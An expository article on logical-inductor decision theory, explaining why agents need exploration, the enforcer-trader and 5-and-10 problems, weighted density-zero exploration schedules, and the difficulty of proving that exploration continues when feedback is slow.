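# Density-zero exploration in logical-inductor decision theory, and the difficulty of proving that it never stops

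## Why an agent guided by a logical inductor has to explore

Density-zero exploration makes a decision-making program sometimes try actions that it does not currently rate as best. The program explores less and less often, so the share of its decisions spent exploring approaches zero, but the expected number of explorations still grows without limit. The idea is part of work on agents that choose using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*, Diffractor (2018) showed that the obvious proof that such an agent keeps exploring forever fails when the agent learns late whether it explored.

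An agent guided by a logical inductor has to explore because of how the inductor forms its probabilities, and because one kind of mistake in them can persist indefinitely.

### Probabilities as market prices

Ordinary probability theory gives no guidance to someone who is unsure about arithmetic. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to describe how to reason well before doing the calculation.

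A logical inductor expresses its beliefs as prices. Every logical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a share costs 75 cents on day n, the inductor gives that sentence a probability of 75% that day. The market relies on a deductive process, a computable list of proved sentences that grows day by day. A standard example is the list whose nth entry holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The list settles bets, but it may take a very long time to reach any particular sentence, and good prices should become accurate before it does.

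The prices stay accurate because traders could make money from inaccurate ones. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares each day based on the prices so far. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning that a program can work out their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without that rule, no price would work for a sentence like "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today", since traders would all buy it below 50 cents and sell it from 50 cents up.

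The exact test is as follows. Call a world any assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n a world is still plausible if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true. Take everything the trader has bought and sold up to day n, including the cash spent and received, and value it in each plausible world. Collect those values over all days:

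{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

Here Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's plausible net worth never falls below some fixed level but can grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for every deductive process.

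Their example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share a day. Until the deductive process lists the sentence on some day t, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false and the trader has lost 50 cents on each share. That loss never exceeds 50 cents times t. From day t on, the shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents on every share, and the total profit grows without limit as the trader keeps buying. The trader's possible net values are therefore bounded below but not above, so these prices cannot belong to a logical inductor.

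As long as a bet remains open, the trader's possible loss in the worst plausible world counts against it. This doesn't stop the trader in this example from succeeding, because a single proof settles all its bets at once.

### An agent that takes the smaller bill

A logical inductor only produces beliefs. To get an agent, someone has to add a rule for acting on them, and the natural rule is to take whichever action has the higher expected utility. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tried this on about the easiest decision there is, a choice between $5 and $10. On day n the agent Aₙ outputs 5 or 10, and its utility Uₙ is Aₙ/10, so that taking the 5 is worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. The agent's program is

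```
A_n =  5    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
       10   otherwise
```

where E_n stands for the expected value according to the prices on day n. The inductor computes such an expectation by averaging the prices of the sentences "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n" and so on up to "U > (n−1)/n". For a conditional expectation, each of those prices gives way to a conditional one, which is the price of "U > i/n and A = 10" divided by the price of "A = 10".

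One would hope that the agent settles on 10. Garrabrant showed that for some logical inductors it settles on 5, and stays there.

The trick depends on conditional contracts, which are bets on an outcome given an action, cancelled if the agent does not take that action. Sam Eisenstat, replying to a question under Garrabrant's post, pointed out that traders can build these out of ordinary shares. Suppose "A = 10" costs 2 cents and "A = 10 and U > 0.5" costs a tenth of a cent, which makes the conditional price 0.05. A trader buys one share of the longer sentence and sells 0.05 shares of the shorter one, for a net cost of zero. If the agent takes the 5, both sentences are false and the position is worth nothing. If the agent takes the 10, the trader makes 95 cents if the utility exceeds 0.5 and loses 5 cents otherwise.

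Now suppose that one trader starts out with most of the money in the market. Diffractor's name for it is the enforcer trader. Each day goes like this:

1. The enforcer puts its wealth into conditional contracts that hold the expected utility of taking the 5 near 0.5 and the expected utility of taking the 10 near 0.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.
3. The utility comes out at 0.5. The contracts conditional on taking the 5 were correctly priced, so the enforcer loses nothing on them.
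4. The contracts conditional on taking the 10 are void. The enforcer was badly wrong about what the 10 would bring, and it pays nothing for that either.
5. The enforcer has as much money as it had in the morning, and does the same thing the next day.

Other traders can bet against it. A trader that buys high utility given the 10 is buying underpriced contracts, but these are also void because the agent takes the 5. The trader never collects, so it never becomes rich enough to move the estimate. The agent keeps taking the 5, and no trader exploits the market.

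The definition of a logical inductor allows one trader to have most of the money. The construction in *Logical Induction* lists all the efficiently computable traders, caps the losses of each at a budget b, and mixes them, giving the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. It then looks for prices at which the mixture can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. The proof requires every trader to have positive weight and the total money at risk to be finite, and it works whichever trader has the largest share.

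Garrabrant's one condition is that the deductive process must determine the agent's action and utility before the next round, so that the enforcer's money is free again by then. Where that fails, the enforcer can use the same strategy on a more widely spaced subsequence of days that meets the condition.

### Why the inductor does not notice

A logical inductor is good at learning how sentences relate to one another, and the relation here is simple. If the agent takes the 10, the utility is 1, so "A = 10" and "A = 10 and U = 1" are true in exactly the same consistent worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in such a case the gap between the two prices on day n must shrink to zero as n grows. But if the agent always takes the 5, both prices shrink to zero, and their ratio, which is the conditional probability of U = 1 given A = 10, need not approach 1. If "A = 10" is priced at a millionth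 of a dollar, a trader who notices the mispricing can gain at most a millionth of a dollar per share.

*Logical Induction* notes that an inductor's beliefs conditional on a logical impossibility may well be reasonable, especially if the impossibility takes a long time to prove, but that no theorem guarantees this. For example, before 1994 a mathematician could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem is proved, everything follows from its negation, and the inductor's probability for the negation goes to zero. For a deterministic program, every action it does not take is an impossible case of this kind.

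The enforcer example shows that some logical inductor leads the agent to choose badly, but leaves open whether a typical one would. A commenter called William_S asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the basic difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people fall back on something like worst-case analysis. Eisenstat expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very powerful agents, but calls that a difficult question. The example does establish that the logical induction criterion alone cannot guarantee good choices, so anyone who wants that guarantee has to add something.

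### The same fault in agents that search for proofs

The fault predates logical inductors, and it can arise without a rich adversary. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that chooses between the same two bills by searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the 5, even though it would get 10 by taking the 10.

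The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill.

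Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the general pattern a spurious counterfactual. A false claim about an action's consequences keeps the agent from taking the action, and while the agent avoids it, nothing corrects the claim. Searching for short proofs first helps in this case because the non-spurious proofs are short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they do not get much longer as the world gets more complicated, whereas non-spurious ones do.

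Researchers on proof-based agents had a remedy called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering utilities, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* shows why this works. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, and a halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops.) Suppose the agent's proof system proves both that action 1 yields a utility of 42 and that action 1 yields a utility of 1,000,000. These cannot both hold if the agent takes action 1, so the system also proves that the agent does not take it. The chicken rule then makes the agent take action 1, so the system has proved something false. A system that proves only truths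 therefore never proves both utilities.

The two lines of work are similar enough that some fixes carry over. A commenter called cousin_it noted under Garrabrant's post that proof-based agents with a halting oracle, or in a suitable modal logic, don't need the chicken rule, and suggested that the problem came from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. Eisenstat agreed that provability ideas can repair the 5-and-10 example itself. It is enough to make the inductor's prices propositionally consistent, so that they obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day and not just in the limit, and to give every sentence already proved a probability of 1. Once the inductor has a proof that taking the 10 yields a utility of 1, "A = 10" and "A = 10 and U = 1" must have exactly the same price. Their ratio is then 1 whenever that price is above zero, and traders can't lower it, however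 much money they have.

So the 5-and-10 problem, taken literally, does not require exploration. Eisenstat's point was that it illustrates the cases of real interest, where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience. Fixing the logic does not help in those cases, because the agent has no proof to constrain the prices.

### A clause that forces the agent to explore

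If the agent has to learn from experience, it needs some experience of each action. Garrabrant's attempted fix, which he presents as the counterpart of the chicken rule, puts two lines in front of the old program:

```
A_n =  5    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε
       10   if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε
       5    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
       10   otherwise
```

P_n is the price on day n, which serves as the market's probability, and ε is a small fixed number called the exploration threshold. If the probability that the agent will take an action is below ε, the agent takes it. The agent compares utilities only when neither action's probability is below ε.

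The agent explores because of how it interacts with the market, not because its program uses randomness. Suppose the enforcer is still holding the expected utility of taking the 10 near zero, so that the agent prefers the 5. If the price of "A = 10" stayed above ε forever and the agent never took the 10, a trader could sell that sentence every day and keep at least ε per share. A logical inductor does not allow such a steady profit, so the price has to dip below ε from time to time. Each time it does, the agent takes the 10, which makes the sentence true despite its low price. Traders could profit by buying if the price were well below ε or by selling if it were well above, so the price hovers around ε and the agent's explorations look random to the market.

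This ruins the enforcer. When the agent takes the 10, the utility is 1, and the contracts on which the enforcer bet that it would be about 0 settle. The enforcer loses nearly a dollar on each. However much money it started with, it cannot cover these losses forever, and the money passes to traders who predicted the utility of the 10 correctly. The estimated utility of taking the 10 rises, and the agent starts choosing the 10 because that estimate is higher than the one for the 5. Garrabrant states that this agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a proportion ε of days, in the sense that the lower density of the days on which it takes the 5 (the limit inferior of their share of all days so far) is at most ε.

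William_S wondered whether the agent could avoid exploring if, before each decision, wealthy traders bet on every action so that the market always gave each one a probability of at least ε. The agent would then start each decision believing it might take any action, without being forced to take it. Eisenstat replied that this would not make the enforcer lose money. The enforcer's contracts are void unless the agent takes the action they are conditional on, so it loses nothing when the market raises the probability of an action the agent never takes. The enforcer can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

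Demski and Garrabrant reach the same conclusion by a different argument. A real agent can never be quite certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. People often suggest that this doubt is enough to make the agent's conditional beliefs well defined, which is true, but it does not make those beliefs sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path and can imagine going right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane, with all sorts of bad consequences, so going right looks terrible. Always going left for this reason is a mistake, and more uncertainty of the same kind would not correct it.

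They add the condition that the agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, which Garrabrant's clause meets by design. If the agent could predict this, it might treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about ordinary decisions. Forcing the agent to act against its own confident predictions is a good way to prevent this.

The clause creates two problems. An action taken to explore may have different effects from the same action taken by choice, which causes trouble in Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. Garrabrant points out a simpler problem: an agent that makes many decisions and takes a bad action with probability ε each time may eventually do something disastrous. Diffractor observes that ruining the enforcer does not require a constant ε, so the natural next step is to let the exploration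 rate fall to zero.

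## Choosing an exploration rate that falls to zero

By August 2017, Scott Garrabrant had thought of a schedule on which an agent explores less and less while still defeating the enforcer trader. The agent must explore often enough to bankrupt any enforcer, however rich, but rarely enough that it loses almost nothing by exploring in the long run.

Let r(n) be the probability that the agent explores on step n, when it makes its day-n decision. The expected number of explorations in the first N steps is r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N). (Whether an agent that reads its own market actually explores this often needs a separate proof.) Suppose the enforcer loses a dollar each time the agent tries the action that the enforcer has been making look bad. Its expected loss over all time, in dollars, is the sum of all the rates. This sum has to be infinite, because a rich enough enforcer could afford a finite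 expected loss and continue forever.

The utility an agent loses by exploring depends on r(n) itself. In the choice between $5 and $10, taking the wrong bill lowers utility by 0.5, so exploration on step n lowers it by at most 0.5 × r(n) on average. This loss goes to zero if r(n) does, provided that each exploration affects only its own step.

Here is how three simple rates compare:

| Rate on step n | Expected explorations in a million steps | Expected explorations over all time | Bankrupts the enforcer? | Cost per step goes to zero? |
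|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | infinite | yes | no |
| 2⁻ⁿ | about 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1/n | about 14.4 | infinite | yes, if it bets on every step | yes |

At a fixed exploration rate of 1%, the agent never gets any closer to acting optimally. A rate of 2⁻ⁿ at step n falls too quickly. After step 20, the chance that the agent will ever explore again is less than one in a million, so an enforcer with money left by then is almost certainly safe. A rate of 1/n also falls to zero, but the expected number of explorations in the first N steps grows roughly like the natural logarithm of N, which has no upper limit. This growth is very slow, reaching only about 28 explorations after a trillion steps.

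### An enforcer that picks its days

The trouble with 1/n is the condition in the table. Nothing obliges an enforcer to bet on every step.

Suppose that the decisions on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on matter more than the others, and that the enforcer bets against the good action only on those steps. On step 2ᵏ the agent explores with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected number of explorations on powers of two is

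1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1.

Of the 14.4 explorations expected in the first million steps, only one should fall on a power of two. The enforcer loses no money on the other 13.4, because it has no bets on those steps. The agent can learn that the $10 bill is better on all other steps and still take the $5 bill on every power of two. Traders that have learned from the other steps can't correct this, because the enforcer still outspends them on powers of two.

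With Garrabrant's exploration clause, things can go even worse, because the agent explores the 10 only when the price of "A = 10" falls below the threshold, here 1/n. Three traders can stop that from happening on any power of two:

1. One is the enforcer, which holds the expected utility of taking the 10 at zero and, as before, loses nothing.
2. Another holds the price of "A = 10" just above 1/n, so that the clause never applies. It is buying shares that will be worthless, but on step 2ᵏ each one costs only about 1/2ᵏ dollars. One share on every power of two costs about a dollar in total.
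3. The last holds the expected utility of taking the 5 above zero, which is easy, since the 5 really does bring 0.5.

With a fixed threshold of 1%, the trader in the middle would pay a cent per share on every step it wanted to block, so its total cost would grow without limit. A falling threshold makes blocking cheap enough for the trader to continue forever.

The exploration rate has to fall to zero on the powers of two as well, but much more slowly than 1/n does there. If the agent explored with certainty on every power of two, it would explore only 19 times in the first million steps, so the share of steps spent exploring would still go to zero. But it would waste exactly the decisions that were supposed to matter most.

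Replacing 1/n with another simple formula doesn't help either. If the rate falls to zero and a trader can compute it in polynomial time, the trader can bet on a step where the rate is below 1/2, then on a later step where it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. There is always another suitable step, but the expected total number of explorations on these steps is less than 1.

### Covering every set a trader could pick

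The agent therefore needs an infinite expected number of explorations on every infinite set of steps that an enforcer might choose. Traders in this market must be efficiently computable, so to begin with it is enough to cover the sets that a program can pick out in polynomial time. Covering every infinite set would be impossible, because any rate that falls to zero has a finite sum on some sparse enough set.

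There are infinitely many of these, but they can go in a list. No general test can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the list uses programs that provably do. One way to get them is to fit each program with a timer that cuts it off after a polynomial number of steps. Now give every set X on the list a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. Halving each time would do: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The exploration rate is

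r(n) = Σ p(X) · Xₙ, summed over all sets X on the list,

where Xₙ is 1/k if n is the kth element of X, and 0 if n is not in X. Each set in effect runs its own 1/n schedule, counting only its own elements, and the agent adds these schedules together according to their weights.

Suppose the set of all steps has weight 1/2, the even numbers 1/4 and the powers of two 1/8. Step 16 is the 16th step, the 8th even number and the 4th power of two (starting from 2), so each set contributes 1/32, for a total of about 9.4%. On step 1,048,576, which is the 20th power of two, the first two sets together contribute less than one in a million, but the powers of two still contribute 1/8 × 1/20, or about 0.6%. The next step is odd, so the powers of two contribute nothing to it.

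The proof that this bankrupts an enforcer on any listed set takes one line. On the kth element of X the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k, so the expected number of explorations on X is at least

p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite for every infinite X, because p(X) is positive.

The rate r(n) still goes to zero, even though infinitely many schedules are running at once. For any small δ > 0, some finite number of sets have a total weight of at least 1 − δ/2, because the weights add up to 1. The remaining sets together contribute at most δ/2 on any step, because no Xₙ is ever more than 1. For each of the finitely many sets, Xₙ goes to zero as n grows, so from some step onward all of these Xₙ are below δ/2. Their weights add up to at most 1, so together they also contribute at most δ/2. From that step on, r(n) is at most δ.

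The proof doesn't show when that step arrives, and it may be extremely late. For example, a set with a weight of 0.01 makes the rate at least 0.1% on its tenth element, even if its elements are astronomically far apart.

An agent on this schedule needs more computing time than the traders it is guarding against. If a trader could compute r(n) in polynomial time, it could wait for steps with rates below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as before. Those steps would form an efficiently computable set with a finite expected number of explorations, which the proof above rules out. So a program can calculate the rate to any accuracy, but not in polynomial time.

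### How long the agent takes to explore once

The expected number of explorations in X can be infinite in total and still take a very long time to reach one. If X has a weight of 0.01, its own schedule yields one expected exploration when 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K reaches 100, which takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ elements of X. If X is the powers of two, the number of that step has more than 10⁴² digits. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the wait to about 12,400 elements, but at most ten sets can have a weight that high. Other sets that overlap with X may add some exploration, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

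Much of this delay comes from the choice of 1/k, but the two proofs work for any sequence that never exceeds 1, falls to zero and has an infinite sum. With 1/√k, a set with a weight of 0.01 would get its first expected exploration after about 2,600 elements. However, the agent would also explore more often. Over the first million steps, a rate of 1/√n gives about 2,000 explorations instead of 14. The theory gives no reason to prefer either rate, because it requires only that the loss from exploring eventually vanish.

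### An allowance that can be saved up

A later theory places nearly the same two requirements on money. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses before each decision. A hypothesis here is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that keeps promising too much runs out of money.

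A good hypothesis might also run out of money, or never have enough to win an auction, so the agent gives each hypothesis an allowance. Each one must receive an infinite amount over all time, so that the agent can't reject it forever without testing it. But the average total paid out per round must tend to zero, because the total limits how far the agent can overestimate its own rewards. Paying the ith hypothesis 2⁻ⁱ/n in round n would meet both conditions.

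This is a plain 1/n schedule, but it still works on the powers of two because a hypothesis can save what it collects. A hypothesis that bids only on powers of two collects about 0.69 × 2⁻ⁱ between one power and the next, and that amount never shrinks. A probability of exploring applies to a single step and can't be carried over to a later one, so the exploration schedule needs a separate count for every set.

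However, the agent again needs more computing power than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't be computed within the hypotheses' time limit if it keeps facing real choices and estimating less than the maximum reward. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, predict the maximum reward for a different option, and never be tested. Their construction needs only the hypotheses' time limit multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

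### Picking steps by price

Even the weighted schedule leaves a gap, because traders can choose their steps based on the market's prices instead of fixing them in advance.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe such choices in general using divergent weightings, which give every step a number between 0 and 1 such that the numbers add up to infinity. If the numbers are all 0 or 1, the weighting picks out an infinite set of steps, and fractions let a step count in part. A weighting is generable from the market if an efficiently computable recipe gives each number as a continuous function of the prices so far. For example, a step's weight might be 0 when some sentence costs 50 cents or less, 1 when it costs more than 51 cents, and rise in proportion to the price in between. They point out that the generable divergent weightings are a larger class than the efficiently computable ones.

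An enforcer could exploit this difference. It can't compute the exploration rate, but it may be able to estimate it from the market price of the sentence saying that the agent explores on step n. Suppose it makes its kth bet against the good action only when that sentence costs less than 1/2ᵏ dollars, with a gradual cut-off to keep its orders continuous. The prices on the days it picks then add up to at most about a dollar. If those prices are roughly accurate, the agent should explore at most about once in total over those days. The weighted schedule doesn't guarantee more exploration than this, because days picked this way need not form a set on its list.

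In *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*, Diffractor therefore starts with the generable weighting that corresponds to the enforcer's trades, and lets the exploration rate fall along that weighting.

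## Proving that exploration never stops when feedback is slow

Exploration rates that add up to infinity do not by themselves guarantee that an agent explores infinitely often. *Density Zero Exploration*, the post that sets out Garrabrant's weighted schedule, shows only that the sum is infinite. That would be enough if the agent decided whether to explore by tossing a new coin on every step. The second Borel–Cantelli lemma guarantees that, with probability 1, infinitely many events in a sequence happen if the events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity. An agent whose coin gave it a 1/n chance of exploring on step n would therefore almost certainly never stop exploring.

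If the events aren't independent, this can fail. Suppose the agent draws a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and explores on step n if the number is below 1/n. The chance of exploring on step n is still 1/n, so the expected number of explorations is still infinite. But if the number is 0.03, the agent explores on steps 1 to 33 and never again.

An agent guided by a logical inductor explores when a price falls below a threshold, and a deterministic computation, not a coin flip, produces both the price and the action. In Garrabrant's talk *What Would I Do?* (2020), the simplest example is a program that goes left if it gives "left" a probability below one half, and otherwise goes right. The market can't predict its choices, but a reply in the discussion of the talk points out that the share of lefts need not settle at one half and only has to come arbitrarily close to it infinitely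 often. The choices are "not locally independent", and the program might go left for an enormous number of steps in a row.

One solution would be to give the agent a source of true randomness. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in *Logical Induction* that an inductor could have access to randomness through one random bit added to the market each day, but they don't pursue this. Without such a source, the proof has to use the fact that no trader can exploit the market.

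### Selling the exploration sentence

Diffractor's first attempt at a proof went roughly as follows. The exploration threshold is 1/k on the kth step on which the enforcer bets. While the enforcer succeeds, the agent takes the 10 only when it explores, so "A = 10" can serve as the exploration sentence, the sentence saying that the agent explores on that step.

Now suppose that the agent explores only finitely many times. After the last exploration, the price of the exploration sentence can never fall below 1/k, since that would make the agent explore again. Yet the sentence is false every time. A trader that sells one share on each step takes in at least 1/k dollars and never has to pay anything out. Its income is at least a tail of

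1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which has no upper limit. Any explorations before that point cost the trader at most a dollar each, and there are only finitely many of them. The trader exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor, so the agent must explore infinitely often.

This works if the deductive process settles each step before the trader has to sell again. If the process falls behind, the trader will have sold more and more shares that might still turn out to be worth a dollar each. In general, its worst plausible net worth is what it would have if the agent had explored on all the unsettled steps. The trader also risks much more than it receives for each share. On step 1,000, for example, it takes in a tenth of a cent and risks 99.9 cents.

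### Too much debt or too little income

Diffractor describes two ways in which slow feedback makes the seller's strategy fail, but gives no figures. Suppose, for example, that the agent makes its kth decision on day k and never explores, the exploration sentence costs exactly 1/k, and the deductive process doesn't settle step k until day 2ᵏ.

A trader that sells one share every day has collected about $7.49 by day 1,000. By then the deductive process has settled only the first nine steps, so 991 shares are still open. If the agent had explored on every unsettled step, the trader would be about $983.50 in debt. By day one million it has collected $14.39 and has 999,981 open shares. Its worst plausible net worth falls without bound, by almost a dollar a day, so the trader does not count as exploiting the market even though it wins every bet.

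The trader could instead wait for each result before selling again. It then sells on steps 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and collects

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/65,536 ≈ $1.81.

The trader can next sell on a step whose number has 19,729 digits, and that sale brings in almost nothing. The trader has bounded debt, but its profit is also bounded.

No compromise between the two strategies works in this example. On day 65,536 the deductive process has settled nothing after step 16, so any shares sold on steps 17 to 65,536 are still open. Each sold for at most 1/17 of a dollar, so earning a dollar over that stretch requires at least 17 open shares. Earning a dollar over the next stretch requires more than 65,000. A trader that starts on step 2, is willing to lose $1 and stakes all its earnings can never collect as much as $3 in total. Buying shares back early would free money only if their price had fallen,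 and the price might stay at 1/k until the result arrives.

The delay doesn't have to be exponential, either. The table gives the total income of a patient seller, which holds one share at a time, for several delays.

| When the deductive process settles step k | Steps on which the patient seller sells | Total income if the agent never explores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days later | 1, 11, 21, 31, … | unlimited |
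| √k days later, rounded up | 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 16, … | about $2.64 |
| on day 2k | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | $2 |
| on day 2ᵏ | 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, … | about $1.81 |

A constant delay is harmless because selling on every tenth step, for example, still gives an infinite sum. But even a delay that grows as the square root of k is too long.

None of this is an example of an agent that stops exploring. Diffractor still very strongly expected exploration to continue forever on any weighting generable from the market, but couldn't use the obvious trader to prove it.

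### Why waiting is harmless in other proofs

Many proofs in *Logical Induction* use traders that wait for slow feedback, and these proofs work because the profit on each trade doesn't shrink.

For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can efficiently generate a sequence of theorems, the inductor learns to give the nth one a probability close to 1 by day n, however long its proof is. Suppose instead that, for infinitely many n, a share in the nth theorem cost less than 95 cents on day n. A trader could buy one share, wait until the deductive process lists the theorem, make at least 5 cents, and then look for the next cheap one. Its total profit would grow without limit even if the trades were a million days apart, because there are infinitely many of them and each earns at least 5 cents. A seller of exploration sentences can also make infinitely many trades, but the longer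 it waits, the less the next one is worth.

Spacing out bets also solves a problem that arises even without exploration. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies forecasters that may have to wait longer and longer for results. In its example, forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, the next ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and they see each result only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, but a forecaster who is always certain of heads will have the better total score whenever the latest coin lands heads, because that coin accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions so far. The lead keeps changing forever, so total scores can't identify the better forecaster.

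Their solution is to compare two forecasters only on a sparse sequence of predictions, each made after the previous result is known. Each coin then counts at most once, and the gambler loses its advantage. The comparison also includes only predictions on which the two forecasters differ by more than a fixed amount, so a good forecaster's expected advantage per comparison has a fixed minimum. The seller of exploration sentences has no such minimum.

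### The assumption that Diffractor added

In a later comment, Diffractor wrote that the difficulty "isn't really an issue" and marked the post as deprecated, "still right, just not that relevant". The comment adds an assumption about feedback. Some function f must pick out a sequence of steps f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, such that the agent's exploration on step f(n) is always settled by day f(n+1). Diffractor concludes that if the set A of steps that matter contains such a sequence B, then the agent explores infinitely often on B, and therefore on A.

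The function must be what Garrabrant and colleagues call a deferral function, which means that f(n) is greater than n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The time limit depends on f(n) rather than n because f may grow extremely fast. A trader doesn't need to compute the day of its next bet far in advance. It only needs to check whether the day has come, and by then it has had much longer to compute. In the example with a delay of 2ᵏ, one suitable function has f(1) = 2 and f(n+1) = 2 raised to the power f(n), giving 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on.

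Diffractor refers to the section of *Logical Induction* on calibration, where deferral functions appear in a theorem called Unbiasedness From Feedback. By this theorem, the weighted average difference between the inductor's prices and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one) goes to zero under three conditions. The sentences must form an efficiently computable sequence, and the theory must be able to prove or refute each one. The weighting must be divergent, generable from the market, and positive only on days picked out by a strictly increasing deferral function f. A program must be able to determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in time proportional to f(n+1).

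This theorem contains the right condition, but it doesn't directly prove that exploration continues. If the exploration sentence is priced at 1/k dollars on the kth chosen step, its average price over the first million of those steps is about 0.0014% of a dollar, and the average keeps falling towards zero. If the agent explores only finitely often, the share of those steps on which it explores also goes to zero. The difference between the two averages then goes to zero, as the theorem requires, even though the agent has stopped exploring.

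The trader in the theorem's proof doesn't solve the problem either. It closes each bet at the market price on day f(n+1) and relies on that price being within some fixed margin ε of the truth. This is accurate enough to detect a bias of fixed size, but a profit of 1/k eventually falls below any ε. The seller of exploration sentences therefore has to wait for the deductive process to settle each share.

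### Testing the repair

Diffractor's comment doesn't work out what the exploration rate must be on B. With the plain 1/k schedule, the argument still fails, because the rates on steps 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on add up to only about 0.81. The assumption lets the seller make infinitely many bets without going deeply into debt, but its total income is still finite, as it was for the patient seller above.

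Under the weighted schedule, if B is an efficiently computable set with weight p(B), the exploration rate on its jth element is at least p(B)/j, however far apart the elements are. For example, with a weight of 0.01, the rate on the fourth element, step 65,536, is at least 0.25%, about 164 times the plain rate. On the fifth element it is at least 0.2%, while the plain rate has more than 19,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

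The proof can then go as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent takes the 10 only finitely many times on B, say M times.
2. From some point on, the price of "A = 10" on the jth element of B is at least p(B)/j, because a lower price would make the agent explore.
3. A trader sells one share on every element of B. It sells at whatever the market price is, so it doesn't have to compute the exploration rate.
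4. By the time it sells again, the deductive process has settled its last sale. At most one share is ever open, so the trader's plausible net worth never falls below −(M + 1) dollars.
5. Its income is at least p(B) times a tail of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The trader exploits the market, and this contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

So the agent must take the 10 infinitely often on B, either by exploring or because it has come to prefer the 10. In both cases, an enforcer that bets against the 10 on all of A loses money infinitely often.

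### Whether suitable steps always exist

We still need to check how much Diffractor's assumption rules out. Let A be any infinite, efficiently computable set of steps, and suppose the deductive process eventually settles whether the agent explored on each of them. The natural way to build B is to pick a step from A, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then pick the next step in A.

A deductive process only has to be computable, so working out which sentences it has proved by day m might take longer than any polynomial in m. A trader might therefore be unable to detect in time that a result had arrived.

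Garrabrant and colleagues deal with the same obstacle when they prove that inductors learn the right frequencies for unpredictable sentences, such as 10% for remote digits of π. On day n, their trader checks for at most n computing steps whether the deductive process has settled an earlier bet. It treats the bet as possibly open until a check confirms that it has been settled. The trader may detect a settlement long after it happens, but it eventually detects every one and never counts an open bet as settled.

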